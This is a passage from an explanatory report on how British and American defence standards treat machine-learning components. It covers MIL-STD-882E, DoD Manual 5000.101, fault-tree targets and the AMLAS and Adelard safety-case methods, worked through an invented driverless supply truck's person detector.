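Software falls into five categories of control. "Autonomous" software can cause an accident that no planned, safe intervention could prevent. "Semi-autonomous" software leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to intervene, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately. "Redundant fault tolerant" software issues commands that something else must complete, and several independent mechanisms protect against each hazardous condition. "Influential" software only informs decisions, and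 the operator does not have to act on it to avoid an accident. Software in the last category has no effect on safety.

Control and severity together determine a software criticality index from 1 to 5, which sets the "level of rigour", the minimum analysis and testing required. At index 1, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code and carry out in-depth safety testing. At index 2 they can omit the code analysis, and at index 3 the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires nothing further.

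If the supply vehicle depends entirely on its camera, the detector is autonomous and a missed person could die, so the index is 1. Adding an independent radar that can stop the vehicle would probably make the detector semi-autonomous, but the index for a catastrophic accident would still be 1. Only classing the detector as redundant would relax it to 2. The radar may well prevent deaths and lower the risk rating, but it would not reduce the work required on the detector. Adding a conventional safety monitor, as the Military Aviation Authority suggests, would therefore save an American supplier less effort than a British one.

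Code analysis is a poor fit for an ML component, whose weaknesses come mostly from its training. If the supplier leaves out a task required at index 1, the project must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The program manager must then either pay for the missing work or seek acceptance of a high risk. A project can use a different set of tasks if its armed service formally approves them, which is probably better for an ML component. The bound on the miss rate would count as a result of safety testing, but however tight it was, it would not replace the other tasks.

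The Department says that completing the tasks provides "a level of confidence" in the software. This is confidence in a process and, unlike the confidence level of a bound, is not expressed as a percentage.

### Whether a revision covers AI

No revision of MIL-STD-882E that covers AI was public by early December 2026. In 2023 a speaker at a conference of NDIA, the American defence industry association, noted that the standard had no guidance on AI or ML and was being revised. The only formal change since 2012 was made in September 2023 and concerned harm to civilians, according to *MIL-STD-882E*, a briefing by two Pentagon officials (DeLuca and Vega, 2024).

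By October 2024, a joint working group had identified 62 gaps in MIL-STD-882E but had not decided whether to revise the standard, replace parts of it or cancel it in favour of a civil standard. The Air Force would write a new edition, MIL-STD-882F, only if the group recommended one and a senior council approved it. The Department of Defense still listed the group's work as under way in September 2025. In June 2026, a standards catalogue listed the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) as the current edition, and a local Air Force safety supplement from May, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), still cited 882E. A supplier with an ML component therefore has to work from a standard written in 2012 and agree the adaptations with the customer.

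### Withheld test data under DoD Manual 5000.101

American requirements for AI are more specific about testing than about system safety. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* took effect on 9 December 2024 and covers operational and live-fire testing. Operational testing examines whether equipment works for its users in realistic conditions, and live-fire testing examines how well it survives attack and how lethal it is. Safety is one of many things the testers evaluate.

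The manual distinguishes four datasets:

- Training data, which developers use to build the model. Nobody may use them to evaluate operational performance.
- Validation data, from the same population, which developers use to check learning and adjust the training settings.
- Test data, which developers and testers share and use to assess the finished model.
- Independent test data, which testers withhold from the developers. They must represent operational conditions and have no example in common with the other sets.

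JSP 936 also requires separate verification data, but the American manual is stricter about who may see them. The stricter rule makes an uncertainty bound more credible because developers cannot tune the model, even unintentionally, to data they have never seen. This protection weakens if testers run successive versions on the same set and report each score, since developers can learn from the scores. The manual calls for the independent set to grow over time, which should help if the added examples are really new.

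Two datasets can have no examples in common and still be statistically dependent. Two frames of video taken a second apart are different images, but they show the same person in the same light. If one goes into the training data and the other into the independent set, the detector will look better than it is. The testers would need to keep all the data from each encounter in the same set, and preferably all the data from each day and location.

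The independent set must also contain new kinds of example, to test robustness to changing conditions, and may contain synthetic data. Both help to find weaknesses, but the new examples change the mix of conditions, as edge cases do under JSP 936, and synthetic images support a bound only on the detector's performance in the simulation. The manual has separate requirements for validating simulations, but to apply such a bound to real tracks, the supplier would have to show that the detector fails about as often on real images as on simulated ones. It would be simpler to calculate the bound from real, representative encounters and report the other results separately.

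The manual calls for "robust statistical analysis" and for metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, precision is the share of the detector's alarms that are real, and recall is the share of people it finds. If one image in 100 contains a person, a detector that never reports anyone has an accuracy of 99% and a recall of zero. Only recall corresponds to the miss rate in the supply vehicle's safety claim. The manual leaves the required values to each project and sets no confidence level, so a supplier could report a recall of 99.9% without saying whether the test included 1,000 people or 100,000.

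Testers also have to examine the model as part of the whole system. For example, compressing a model to fit the vehicle's computer can change its behaviour, so a bound measured on the original model may not apply to the installed one. The test organisations should seek access through the contract to the training data, model and training methods in enough detail to evaluate the developer's results. A British independent auditor would find that access useful too.

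The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because the Department considers the test procedures for this type the most mature. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, as well as generative AI and other advanced types, until suitable procedures exist. The manual therefore covers the supply vehicle's detector but not a language model that plans the vehicle's route. The route planner would still need testing under general defence policy, but the supplier and the testers would have to work out the method themselves.

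### Autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09

The supply vehicle is unarmed. If the army added a gun that could select targets and fire at them without further action by an operator, the vehicle would also come under DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose current edition dates from January 2023.

The directive requires rigorous verification of hardware and software, and realistic developmental and operational testing, to help ensure that the weapon functions as expected against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. The weapon must also complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intends. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. If its operating state later changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again to check that it has kept its safety features.

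The directive also calls for designs robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failure, but sets no maximum probability. Such a limit would be hard to demonstrate, because an adversary who adapts does not present a random sample of conditions. Suppose testers hire a team to fool the weapon, and the team succeeds in three attempts out of 100. The result shows that the weakness exists and roughly how easily that team can exploit it. It does not bound the failure rate against a different enemy, who may be better or worse at fooling the weapon. DoD Manual 5000.101 requires live-fire tests to include attempts to deceive the AI and corrupt its data, but these results need to stay separate from a bound based on ordinary use.

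Senior officials review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service, unless an exemption applies. They must be satisfied that it meets the directive's requirements, but they can rely on test reports and plans without a safety case.

### The 2025 assurance framework

The closest American equivalent to a safety case for AI is a proposal, *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025). It recommends building an "assurance case", which has the structure of a safety case but is not limited to safety. Five of the seven authors worked in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and the others worked at the research organisations MITRE and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory.

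Their main reason is that specialists review AI systems separately and can miss problems that fall between their fields. For example, a cyber security team might look for ordinary software vulnerabilities while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical reliability. Neither would notice that a specially printed pattern could make the robot's camera misread a scene and cause an unsafe manoeuvre. Separate reviews also waste time if developers have to repeat tests or rewrite the same results for each office.

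Kapusta and colleagues propose a top claim that the system, if used as defined, will do its job and keep its risks acceptable for its whole life. This is broader than a British safety claim because it includes effectiveness. A detector that stopped the supply vehicle for every bush might pass a safety review, but it would fail this claim because the supplies would never arrive. Combining safety and effectiveness makes the trade-off between them visible, but a strong result on effectiveness could distract reviewers from a weak one on safety. Separate subclaims for each would make this less likely.

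Developers first define the claims, the evidence they will need and who will review it. They then test and improve the system until the reviewers accept the case. After the system enters service, they monitor it and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and when they identify possible new risks. Kapusta and colleagues include the "risks related to the understanding of risks" among those that reviewers must weigh. These are similar to doubt about the argument itself, which an uncertainty bound cannot measure.

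The framework does not set acceptable levels of performance or risk, or prescribe how to assess them. The paper also says that the framework needs more detail and closer alignment with existing policy before projects can apply it. A project could adopt the structure voluntarily, and I expect this would benefit a supplier selling to both the United States and Britain, since much of the case would be reusable in Britain. But the project would still have to complete the risk ratings and acceptance decisions under MIL-STD-882E.

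### Fewer people to check the tests

DoD Manual 5000.101 came from the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the armed services' testing. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop all functions not required by law and cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025). The office had 94 people at the time, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

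The stated aim was to remove redundant work and get equipment to the forces faster. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some projects. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

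Projects on faster procurement routes may get even less scrutiny. In February 2026, the office's oversight list included only 15 of about 110 active projects on one such route (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). Staff warned that the armed services could use these routes to avoid legally required tests.

The legal duty to carry out operational and live-fire testing remains, but it is less certain how closely projects still follow the AI manual. The manual was on the Department's website in April 2025, a month before the order. A supplier should confirm with the test organisation that the manual still applies before planning a trial around it. Even if it does, fewer people are available to check whether the withheld data are independent and representative, which no calculation on those data can establish.

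Outsiders can also get less information than before. The Pentagon has stopped publishing reports on weapons testing, according to an August article (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Suppliers can therefore learn less from the failures of similar equipment. In February, the office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, where most of the people who wrote the assurance framework worked, has since become the Super Intelligence Office. Experts have urged it to publish more about its work, as its predecessor did (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

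### NATO, Europe and Australia

Most other allied documents on AI are too general to establish what evidence a supplier needs. NATO's 2021 principles of responsible use call for well-defined uses, and for testing and assurance within those uses throughout a system's life. They leave certification to existing NATO and national procedures and specify no failure rate or confidence level. NATO has more detailed guidance for conventional software in munitions, AOP-52, and MIL-STD-882E refers contractors to it.

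The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. The European Defence Agency published a white paper on trustworthy AI in 2025, but its recommendations do not replace national certification. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, published by Australia's defence scientists in 2021, offers a checklist, a risk matrix and, for projects with higher ethical risk, a formal plan that the contractor writes. These tools can show who is responsible for a problem, but they do not replace evidence of how often a detector fails.

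A more specific international standard may follow. In September 2025 BSI, the British standards body, circulated a draft of *BS EN IEC 63187-1 Systems engineering* (2025) for comment. The draft covers system safety for complex systems in defence programmes. For now, a supplier selling to several allies has to agree the numerical evidence with each customer.

| Regime | Is a safety case required? | Is a number required? | Is a confidence level stated? | Who accepts the risk? |
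|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: Def Stan 00-056 | Yes | For a safety control, a maximum failure probability or a minimum design integrity | No | The accountable person |
| United States: MIL-STD-882E | No, but the contract may require a safety assessment report | A probability level, based on numerical data where suitable data exist | No | An official whose seniority depends on the risk level |
| United States: DoD Manual 5000.101 | No, but test plans and reports are | Performance metrics, with values left to the project | No | The manual does not assign this; MIL-STD-882E risks go to the officials above |
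| United States: Directive 3000.09 | No | No | No | Senior officials approve development and entry into service |
| United States: proposal by Kapusta and colleagues | An assurance case, if a project adopts the framework | Developers set the criteria | No | Reviewers named in the assurance plan |
| NATO: 2021 principles | No | No | No | Not specified |

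## Setting a numerical safety target for the AI component

None of the documents described so far specifies how often a detector may miss a person, so each project has to work out its own figure. The project starts with an accident rate that the risk owner could tolerate, then works back through everything that has to go wrong for the accident to happen to get a permitted failure probability for the ML component. The arithmetic is short, and most of the effort goes into finding what can go wrong and justifying the tolerable accident rate.

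### Finding what can go wrong

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured brainstorm that began in the chemical industry. A team from several disciplines applies guide-words such as "no", "too much" and "too late" to each flow of material or data in a design. For each deviation this suggests, the team records the causes, consequences and possible safeguards.

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022) ran a HAZOP on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and power cables. When they considered a "wrong value" in the data passing from the object detector to the path planner, they identified misclassification as a cause. The consequences included erratic navigation and a collision with the equipment under inspection. One of their safeguards was a minimum reliability for the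 classifier, which requires a numerical target.

For a supply truck, "too late" is probably the most useful guide-word. A detector that finds every person, but only when it is too late for the truck to stop, would score perfectly in a trial that ignored timing, so the definition of a miss needs a time limit.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from commands. The analysts draw each controller and what it controls, then look for unsafe control actions. A control action can be unsafe because the controller withholds a command, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon. Suppose the truck stops for a soldier, who then crouches behind a crate. The computer no longer detects him and releases the brake. No part has broken and the detector found the soldier before he crouched, so a team that looked only for failures might overlook this accident.

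Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, consider STPA useful for such interactions but find that it often gives no way to turn them into verifiable requirements. "Do not release the brake while a person is on the track" is a good rule for the truck, but it does not specify how reliable the detector must be. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, use a modified HAZOP to find perception errors and a separate analysis to find decisions that would be dangerous even if perception were perfect. A target for the detector's miss rate addresses only perception errors.

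### From the accident to the detector

A fault tree connects these causes to the accident. The analyst puts the accident at the top and works down to basic events, such as a missed detection or a broken part. An OR gate means any one of the events below it is enough to cause the event above it, so their probabilities roughly add up when they are small. An AND gate means all of them must happen, so their probabilities multiply if the events are independent.

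The following example is invented. A driverless supply truck on a training estate may strike a person at most 0.00001 times an hour, which is once in 100,000 hours. Someone is in its path 0.1 times an hour. The truck has an ML detector and a separate radar brake, which misses one person in 100. If every person whom both sensors miss is struck, then:

strikes per hour = encounters per hour × detector miss rate × brake miss rate

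0.00001 = 0.1 × detector miss rate × 0.01

The detector may therefore miss at most one encounter in 100. Without the brake, the limit would be one in 10,000. The trial described earlier, with no misses in 3,000 encounters, would easily support the first target but not the second.

The example assigns the whole allowance to cases where the sensors miss a person. A real project would reserve some of it for worn brakes, steering faults and the soldier behind the crate, which would make the detector's target stricter. Dong and colleagues expect engineers to repeat this process several times, trying different allocations and retraining the model until they find a practical combination.

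Conventional practice leaves software out of such calculations. The Military Aviation Authority's regulation on design safety targets, *RA 1230*, says that software "cannot be assigned a predicted failure probability" and should have qualitative targets based on good design practice. Yet in its 2025 notice on AI, the Authority expects performance targets for AI components.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) offers a way to reconcile the two positions. Although a fixed model's errors are not random, the inputs that cause them arrive with a certain frequency, and Pai counts that frequency as the failure probability. This is a good justification for putting a detector in a fault tree, provided the project team knows the operational profile. It does not cover the ordinary code around the model, which still needs a rigorous development process.

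### When one cause defeats both sensors

Multiplying the two miss rates is valid only if the brake is no more likely to miss a person when the detector has already missed them. Neither *RA 1230* nor a fault tree checks this for the truck. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) identifies as a weakness of fault trees that they assume basic events are independent, and proposes a type of model that represents shared causes explicitly.

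Suppose fog blurs the camera's picture and leaves water on the radar's cover. The brake now misses 1 in 10 of the people the detector misses, instead of 1 in 100. The truck will strike someone 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 times an hour, which is ten times the target. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one cause makes several safeguards fail.

Separate trials of the two sensors might not reveal the problem at all. Suppose one encounter in ten happens in fog, each sensor misses one person in ten in fog, and neither misses anyone in clear weather. Each sensor then has an overall miss rate of one in 100, exactly as the project planned. But all the misses happen in fog, so both sensors miss the same person in one encounter in 1,000 rather than one in 10,000.

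| Arrangement | Share of the detector's misses that the brake also misses | Permitted miss rate for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| No brake | All | 1 in 10,000 |
| Brake that fails independently | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Brake that fog also degrades | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |

The project could require a better detector, keep the truck out of fog, or choose a second sensor with different weaknesses. It could also test the two sensors together and count the people both miss. The project would then not have to assume that the sensors fail independently, but the pair would have to meet a target of one in 10,000 encounters, so the trial would be as long as one for a detector with no brake. Much of the reduction in testing from a second sensor therefore depends on a good argument that the two fail for different reasons.

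### From one encounter to one image

Developers usually measure a detector image by image, so they may want to convert the target again. Pai did this for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A fault tree from earlier work allowed the ML component to miss signs on four flights in 10,000. Because an aircraft meets two signs on an average flight, Pai halved this to two misses per 10,000 taxi operations.

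The component examines 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if it detects it in at least six. It therefore misses a sign only if it fails on at least seven images. If each image were an independent trial, a detector that missed one image in ten would miss about one sign in 20,000, well within the target of one in 5,000. The detector could miss up to about 12.4% of images and still meet the target. Pai set the requirement at 10%.

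Images of the same sign are not independent, because they share the same light, angle and dirt. Pai accepts this but argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting a requirement, as long as nobody uses the assumption to verify the finished component. This defence is only partly convincing, because a detector that missed every image of one sign in ten and no images of the others would meet the 10% requirement but miss 500 times as many signs as the target allows. Pai also keeps the target per taxi operation as a requirement, and that target is safer to test. For the truck, the contract should likewise set the target per encounter and leave the figure per image to the developers.

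The paper acknowledges that Pai's requirements are too optimistic because they do not yet cover false alarms. The truck needs a limit on false alarms too, because a vehicle following closely might hit it from behind if it braked unnecessarily.

### Borrowing an existing risk criterion

All these targets depend on the tolerable accident rate at the top. One option is to take that rate from a limit a regulator already uses. For large civil aircraft, any single failure condition that could directly cause a death or the loss of the aircraft should occur no more than once in a billion flying hours. The figure comes from accident records, in which technical failures caused roughly one crash per ten million flying hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 such failure conditions and divided this crash rate equally among them.

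*RA 1230* uses the same figure for military aircraft based on airliners. For many other military aircraft the benchmark is one in 100 million, and for some uncrewed aircraft outside full certification it can be as lenient as one in 100. The assumption of 100 failure conditions may not suit a simple drone or a very complex aircraft, so the Military Aviation Authority requires projects to validate it.

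Before November 2024, the Military Aviation Authority used a single limit for the whole aircraft, one in a million per flying hour. *MAA/RI/2024/06* (2024), an instruction that accompanied the change, describes the problems with this limit. Users were unsure whether it applied to lost aircraft, deaths or both. Life rafts could affect the result, although the limit was meant to concern the aircraft's design. The systems on board were also "no longer independent".

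A truck project could start from the yearly risk to one person, since it cannot use a figure per flying hour. According to the consultancy Risktec, hazardous industries generally treat a one in 1,000 chance of death per year as the maximum tolerable for a worker, and one in 10,000 for a member of the public. A risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. The Health and Safety Executive chose the limit for workers because it was close to the risk that high-risk groups already faced, so that limit is a poor guide to what a new design can achieve.

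The conversion to a rate per hour also depends on who is exposed. If the truck drives 2,000 hours a year, strikes people at its target rate, and one strike in ten is fatal, it will cause an average of 0.002 deaths a year. If 200 people share this risk equally, each has a one in 100,000 chance of being killed in a year. If the truck nearly always meets the same two storekeepers, each has a one in 1,000 chance, which uses up the whole limit and leaves no allowance for other dangers in their work.

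### Why ALARP does not supply a figure

The ALARP test cannot provide the starting rate, because its result depends on which safeguards are available and what they cost. It can only show that a proposed rate is still too high.

Over ten years, the same truck would cause 0.02 deaths on average. If the project values preventing a death at £2 million, another invented figure, a safeguard that halves the risk is worth £20,000. The project should fit one that costs £10,000, even though the truck already meets its target. If the safeguard costs £60,000, three times its benefit, someone has to decide whether the cost is grossly disproportionate.

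The 2025 edition of the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1210*, on the ownership of risk to life, set no fixed ratio but called for a larger one at higher levels of risk. It also ruled out cost-benefit analysis as the sole basis for an ALARP decision, and warned that only a court, after an accident, can definitively settle whether the argument was valid.

### At least as safe as the driver

Another option is to require the truck to be at least as safe as what it replaces. This principle is called "globally at least equivalent" (GALE) and comes from French railway law. The Military Aviation Authority's AI notice allows it in some cases. The principle is easy to explain and avoids demanding far more of a machine than of a human driver.

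Data on human performance are often missing. Dong and colleagues wanted to compare their underwater vehicle with human divers and remote operators, but warned that a lack of records could prevent this. They urged manufacturers and operators to start collecting the data.

Even an estate with good records may not have enough accidents to set a benchmark. Suppose human drivers have struck one person in 100,000 hours of driving. Their estimated collision rate is then 0.00001 an hour, the same as the truck's target, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be from about one in 18,000 hours to one in four million. A supplier could base the target on the high end of this range and claim that the truck is as safe as a human driver, when human drivers may be much safer. The records also count collisions, not the people drivers failed to see, so they can support a target for the whole truck but not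 for its detector.

It is also unclear which human driver to use as the baseline. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on civilian self-driving vehicles, proposes a "careful and competent" driver, a higher standard than the average driver. The Department found no clear definition of such a driver in the evidence it had gathered, so it based its draft principles on behaviours, such as anticipating hazards, and not on an accident rate. The consultation also cites research by the self-driving company Waymo, which found that its vehicles had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. A military estate will rarely have that much driving to compare.

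An average can also hide differences. The safety charity RoSPA raises this about comparisons with human drivers, whose performance varies with experience, impairment and conditions. The truck might strike fewer people overall but be much worse at detecting soldiers in camouflage. It would then pass a simple GALE comparison while moving the risk onto people who were safer before.

None of the three sources is sufficient alone. A sensible project would probably use an existing criterion as a ceiling, lower it if the human record is clearly better, and then apply the ALARP test to the remaining risk.

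### When a number is false precision

A safety target is only as precise as the least certain figure used to derive it. If nobody has counted the truck's encounters, the true rate might be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.5 an hour. The detector's permitted miss rate would then be anywhere from one in 20 to one in 500, and writing "0.01" in the contract would hide this uncertainty. The army can easily narrow the range by putting a camera on its existing trucks and counting encounters. Until then, it should set the target for the highest plausible encounter rate.

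Some likelihoods cannot be measured, such as how often a future enemy will try to fool the detector or the chance that the HAZOP team overlooked a hazard. A figure for either would be a judgement, and multiplying it by a measured miss rate would make the result look measured too. It is better to describe the likelihood in words, give the reasons, assume a reasonable worst case where Def Stan 00-056 requires it, and add a safeguard that works whatever the true likelihood is. The Health and Safety Executive's *ALARP "at a glance"* accepts terms such as "negligible" alongside probabilities and frequencies. In the 2025 edition of *RA 1210*, the Military Aviation Authority used a matrix of four severities and four likelihoods to encourage "intelligent assessment over subjective and prescriptive numerical assessments".

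A supplier and a regulator, however, may understand a word like "remote" differently. Integrity levels are a compromise between verbal categories and exact figures. The industrial standard IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four levels, each covering a range of failure rates, and engineers must provide more evidence at each higher level. This suits a project whose engineers know roughly how reliable a component must be but cannot defend an exact figure.

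A numerical target can also help designers before anyone can prove that the system meets it. The Military Aviation Authority says its aircraft targets drive safe design by giving each system a share of the permitted risk. For the truck, the calculation shows that the radar brake makes the detector's task up to 100 times easier and that fog can remove most of this benefit. Both conclusions would hold even if the estimated encounter rate were far off.

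A numerical target is least useful when no accepted method could show that the component meets it. Barker and colleagues, following IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, say that no such method exists for controllers that keep learning in open environments. They advise against relying on such a controller alone for a safety function. Requiring it to fail no more than once in 100 encounters would add little, whereas a conventional brake that can always override it would limit the harm.

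## Writing the argument and placing the bound in it

The truck project's target allows the detector to miss at most one encounter in 100, provided the truck has an independent radar brake. The safety case has to show why meeting this target makes the truck safe enough, and why there is good reason to believe the detector meets it. Engineers write this argument from the top down, starting with a claim about the whole truck and dividing it until each remaining claim is small enough for a trial, an analysis or a record to support.

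### From the whole truck to the detector

SACE, a method from the University of York, covers the autonomous system as a whole. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) start from the claim that the system is "sufficiently safe throughout its entire operational life". They split this into one claim about operation inside the defined operating context and another about operation outside it. For the truck, operation outside the context includes driving into unexpected fog or having a soldier take the wheel.

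The method has eight stages. The project team defines the operating context, identifies hazardous scenarios, and writes a "safe operating concept", which specifies how the truck must behave to control those scenarios. It then derives safety requirements, justifies the design, looks for failures that the design might introduce, deals with operation outside the context, and verifies the result. The team repeats the work on requirements, design and failures at each level, from the truck to its subsystems, and each time must show that the new requirements preserve the intent of those above.

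Hawkins and colleagues also call for separate arguments about how much confidence each important item deserves. For example, the team has to argue that the truck handles every hazardous scenario on its list, and also that the list is complete enough. The written definition of the operating context, called the operational design domain (ODD), needs the same kind of argument, because a bound that applies "within the ODD" is of little use if the ODD describes somewhere other than the estate where the truck will work.

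SACE assumes that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe". It does not cover safety management in service or groups of autonomous systems that work together, so a convoy of driverless trucks would need more analysis. It goes only as far as the requirements for individual components. For ML components, Hawkins and colleagues refer readers to AMLAS, another York method.

### The six stages of AMLAS

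Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is one of the sources the Military Aviation Authority suggests. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages, which a team works through alongside development and repeats when a later stage reveals a problem. The truck examples are invented.

| Stage | What the team must produce | Example for the truck |
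|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Descriptions of the component, system and environment, and the safety requirements allocated to the component | Detect a person in time to stop in at least 99 encounters out of 100 |
| 2. Requirements | Performance and robustness requirements for the model, with evidence that they preserve the intent of stage 1 | Ranges of light, rain and dust in which the detector must still work |
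| 3. Data | Data requirements and their justification, three separate data sets, a log of how the team made them, and validation results | Pictures of crouching soldiers taken with the truck's own type of camera |
| 4. Learning | The model, a log of design decisions, and internal test results | The reasons for choosing one candidate model over another |
| 5. Verification | Results on data that the developers have not used, and a justification of those data | Results for people half hidden by crates |
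| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions, a check of the hardware and software, and an integration test plan with results | The same tests repeated on the truck's computer |

Each stage of AMLAS ends with an argument pattern in Goal Structuring Notation, with blanks for the project's details. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking, reports that the whole process yields 34 items of safety evidence.

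Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a car that must recognise stop signs. In stage 1, the detector must find a sign in 95% of video frames when it is within 80 metres, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. In stage 2, they combine these requirements into one figure, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Mean average precision is a standard score that covers missed objects, false alarms and badly placed boxes.

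This score is convenient for developers but a poor basis for a safety bound. Two detectors could have the same score when one misses more signs and the other raises more false alarms, and these errors cause different accidents. Paterson and colleagues expect the team to show that the chosen score satisfies all three original requirements, but they list the choice of precise metrics as an open question. The truck project can avoid the problem by keeping the miss rate per encounter as a separate requirement.

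The data stage creates another difficulty. Training data should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, so in the stop-sign example the team removes German signs that British drivers never see, adds synthetic pictures of heavy rain, and aims for equal numbers of each type of sign. This probably improves the detector, but data with equal numbers of every sign does not resemble any real road.

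Paterson and colleagues want the verification data to over-represent difficult but realistic cases, and recommend collecting the data with "an adversarial mindset". As with the edge cases in JSP 936, the failure rate on such data is not the failure rate in use, so a team could complete all six stages without collecting any data that would support a bound on the rate in use. The truck project should add a random sample of ordinary encounters to stage 5.

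### The templates Adelard wrote for Dstl

AMLAS specifies what a component's developers must produce. A set of templates from the consultancy Adelard focuses more on how the claims fit together. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote them for the defence laboratory Dstl with two uses in mind, a surveillance drone and an autonomous vehicle that carries equipment over roads and grass. The vehicle has only passive defences, such as armour, so it is very similar to the truck.

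Their top claim is that the system is acceptably safe. To support it, a project argues that its requirements capture everything safety demands, that the system meets them when it enters service, and that it will continue to meet them. British land projects often divide their safety cases in much the same way. Five templates fill in the detail:

- Requirements. The project shows that its safety requirements are well defined, complete and valid. Because nobody can guarantee that an ML component will always be right, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a clear threshold of acceptability, such as the truck's one in 100.
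- Hazard analysis. The project shows that it used adequate risk criteria, a suitable process and qualified people, and that the analysis found all the relevant scenarios and possible controls.
- Monitor architecture. Guards watch the ML component and trigger a recovery action, such as slowing down or stopping. An environment guard looks for conditions such as fog, a health guard for signs that the model is unstable, and a behaviour guard for outputs outside set limits. In the example the guards contain no ML, so engineers can assure them by conventional means.
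- ML sensor. One part of the argument draws on real and simulated trials, and the other on how the team developed the sensor.
- Change over time. The project shows that it agrees the right changes, implements them correctly, and has an organisation that can handle changes nobody has yet foreseen.

Bloomfield and colleagues also wrote claims that the evidence available in 2021 might support, and some were very weak. One is that a detector finds 95% of the traffic lights in the city of Vitoria, with 60% confidence. Another is that a self-driving car has at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence, when conventional cars in the United States have about two. The crash figure is based on 110 disengagements of the self-driving system in 1.4 million miles, and most of these disengagements would presumably not have ended in a crash. The bound may well be correct, but it is far too loose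 to show that the car is safe.

The templates do not fully cover the role of human operators or the software platforms that run ML, and in 2021 Adelard had not yet filled them in for a specific vehicle. Paterson and colleagues criticise them for not explaining how to link development work to the structure of the argument. The criticism is fair, but AMLAS largely explains this link, so a project can use the two together.

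### Writing out the detector's branch

Adelard's templates restrict each step of an argument to one of five types. A team can divide a claim into parts, define it more precisely, replace it with an equivalent claim, calculate a value, or bring in evidence. Each step also needs a side claim that explains why the step is valid, and for an uncertainty bound, these side claims contain most of the argument. Authors often leave side claims out of diagrams to save space. Bloomfield and colleagues do this in their own templates, but they say that a real case would have to state and justify the side claims.

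For the truck, the branch could run as follows:

1. Claim. The detector misses at most 1 encounter in 100 within the ODD, at 95% confidence.
2. Definition. An encounter starts when a person enters the truck's path and ends when that person leaves it. The detector misses the person if it does not report them early enough for the truck to stop.
3. Replacement. The miss rate in the trial stands in for the miss rate in use. This requires that the tests represent use and that the tested model is the fielded one.
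4. Calculation. A trial of 300 encounters without a miss supports the claimed limit, by a method that the next section explains. This requires that the trials are independent and that the developers never used the test data.
5. Evidence. The trial report records 300 encounters and no misses. This requires that the labels are right.

If any of these supporting claims is false, the calculation will still produce the same figure, but the figure will not describe the truck.

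#### The tests represent use

*Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997) defines statistical testing as testing with randomly produced cases that are as likely to appear in the test as in actual use. To come close to this, the army could use the truck cameras that count encounters to also log the conditions of those encounters for several months, then draw up a sampling plan from the log. The evidence would be the log, the plan, and a comparison of light, weather, clothing and posture between the log and the trial. The comparison can cover only features that somebody thought to record.

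Safety rules can also make a trial unrepresentative. If everyone has to wear a high-visibility vest, they will be easier to detect than soldiers in camouflage. The army could instead run the detector on trucks with human drivers and record what it reports, without letting it control the brakes. People would then dress and behave normally. The match would still be imperfect, because a human driver may slow down where the driverless truck would not.

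#### The trials are independent

Suppose the 300 encounters come from 30 soldiers who each walk in front of the truck ten times. If the detector finds each soldier either every time or never, the trial contains only 30 independent results. The 95% bound is then about 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100.

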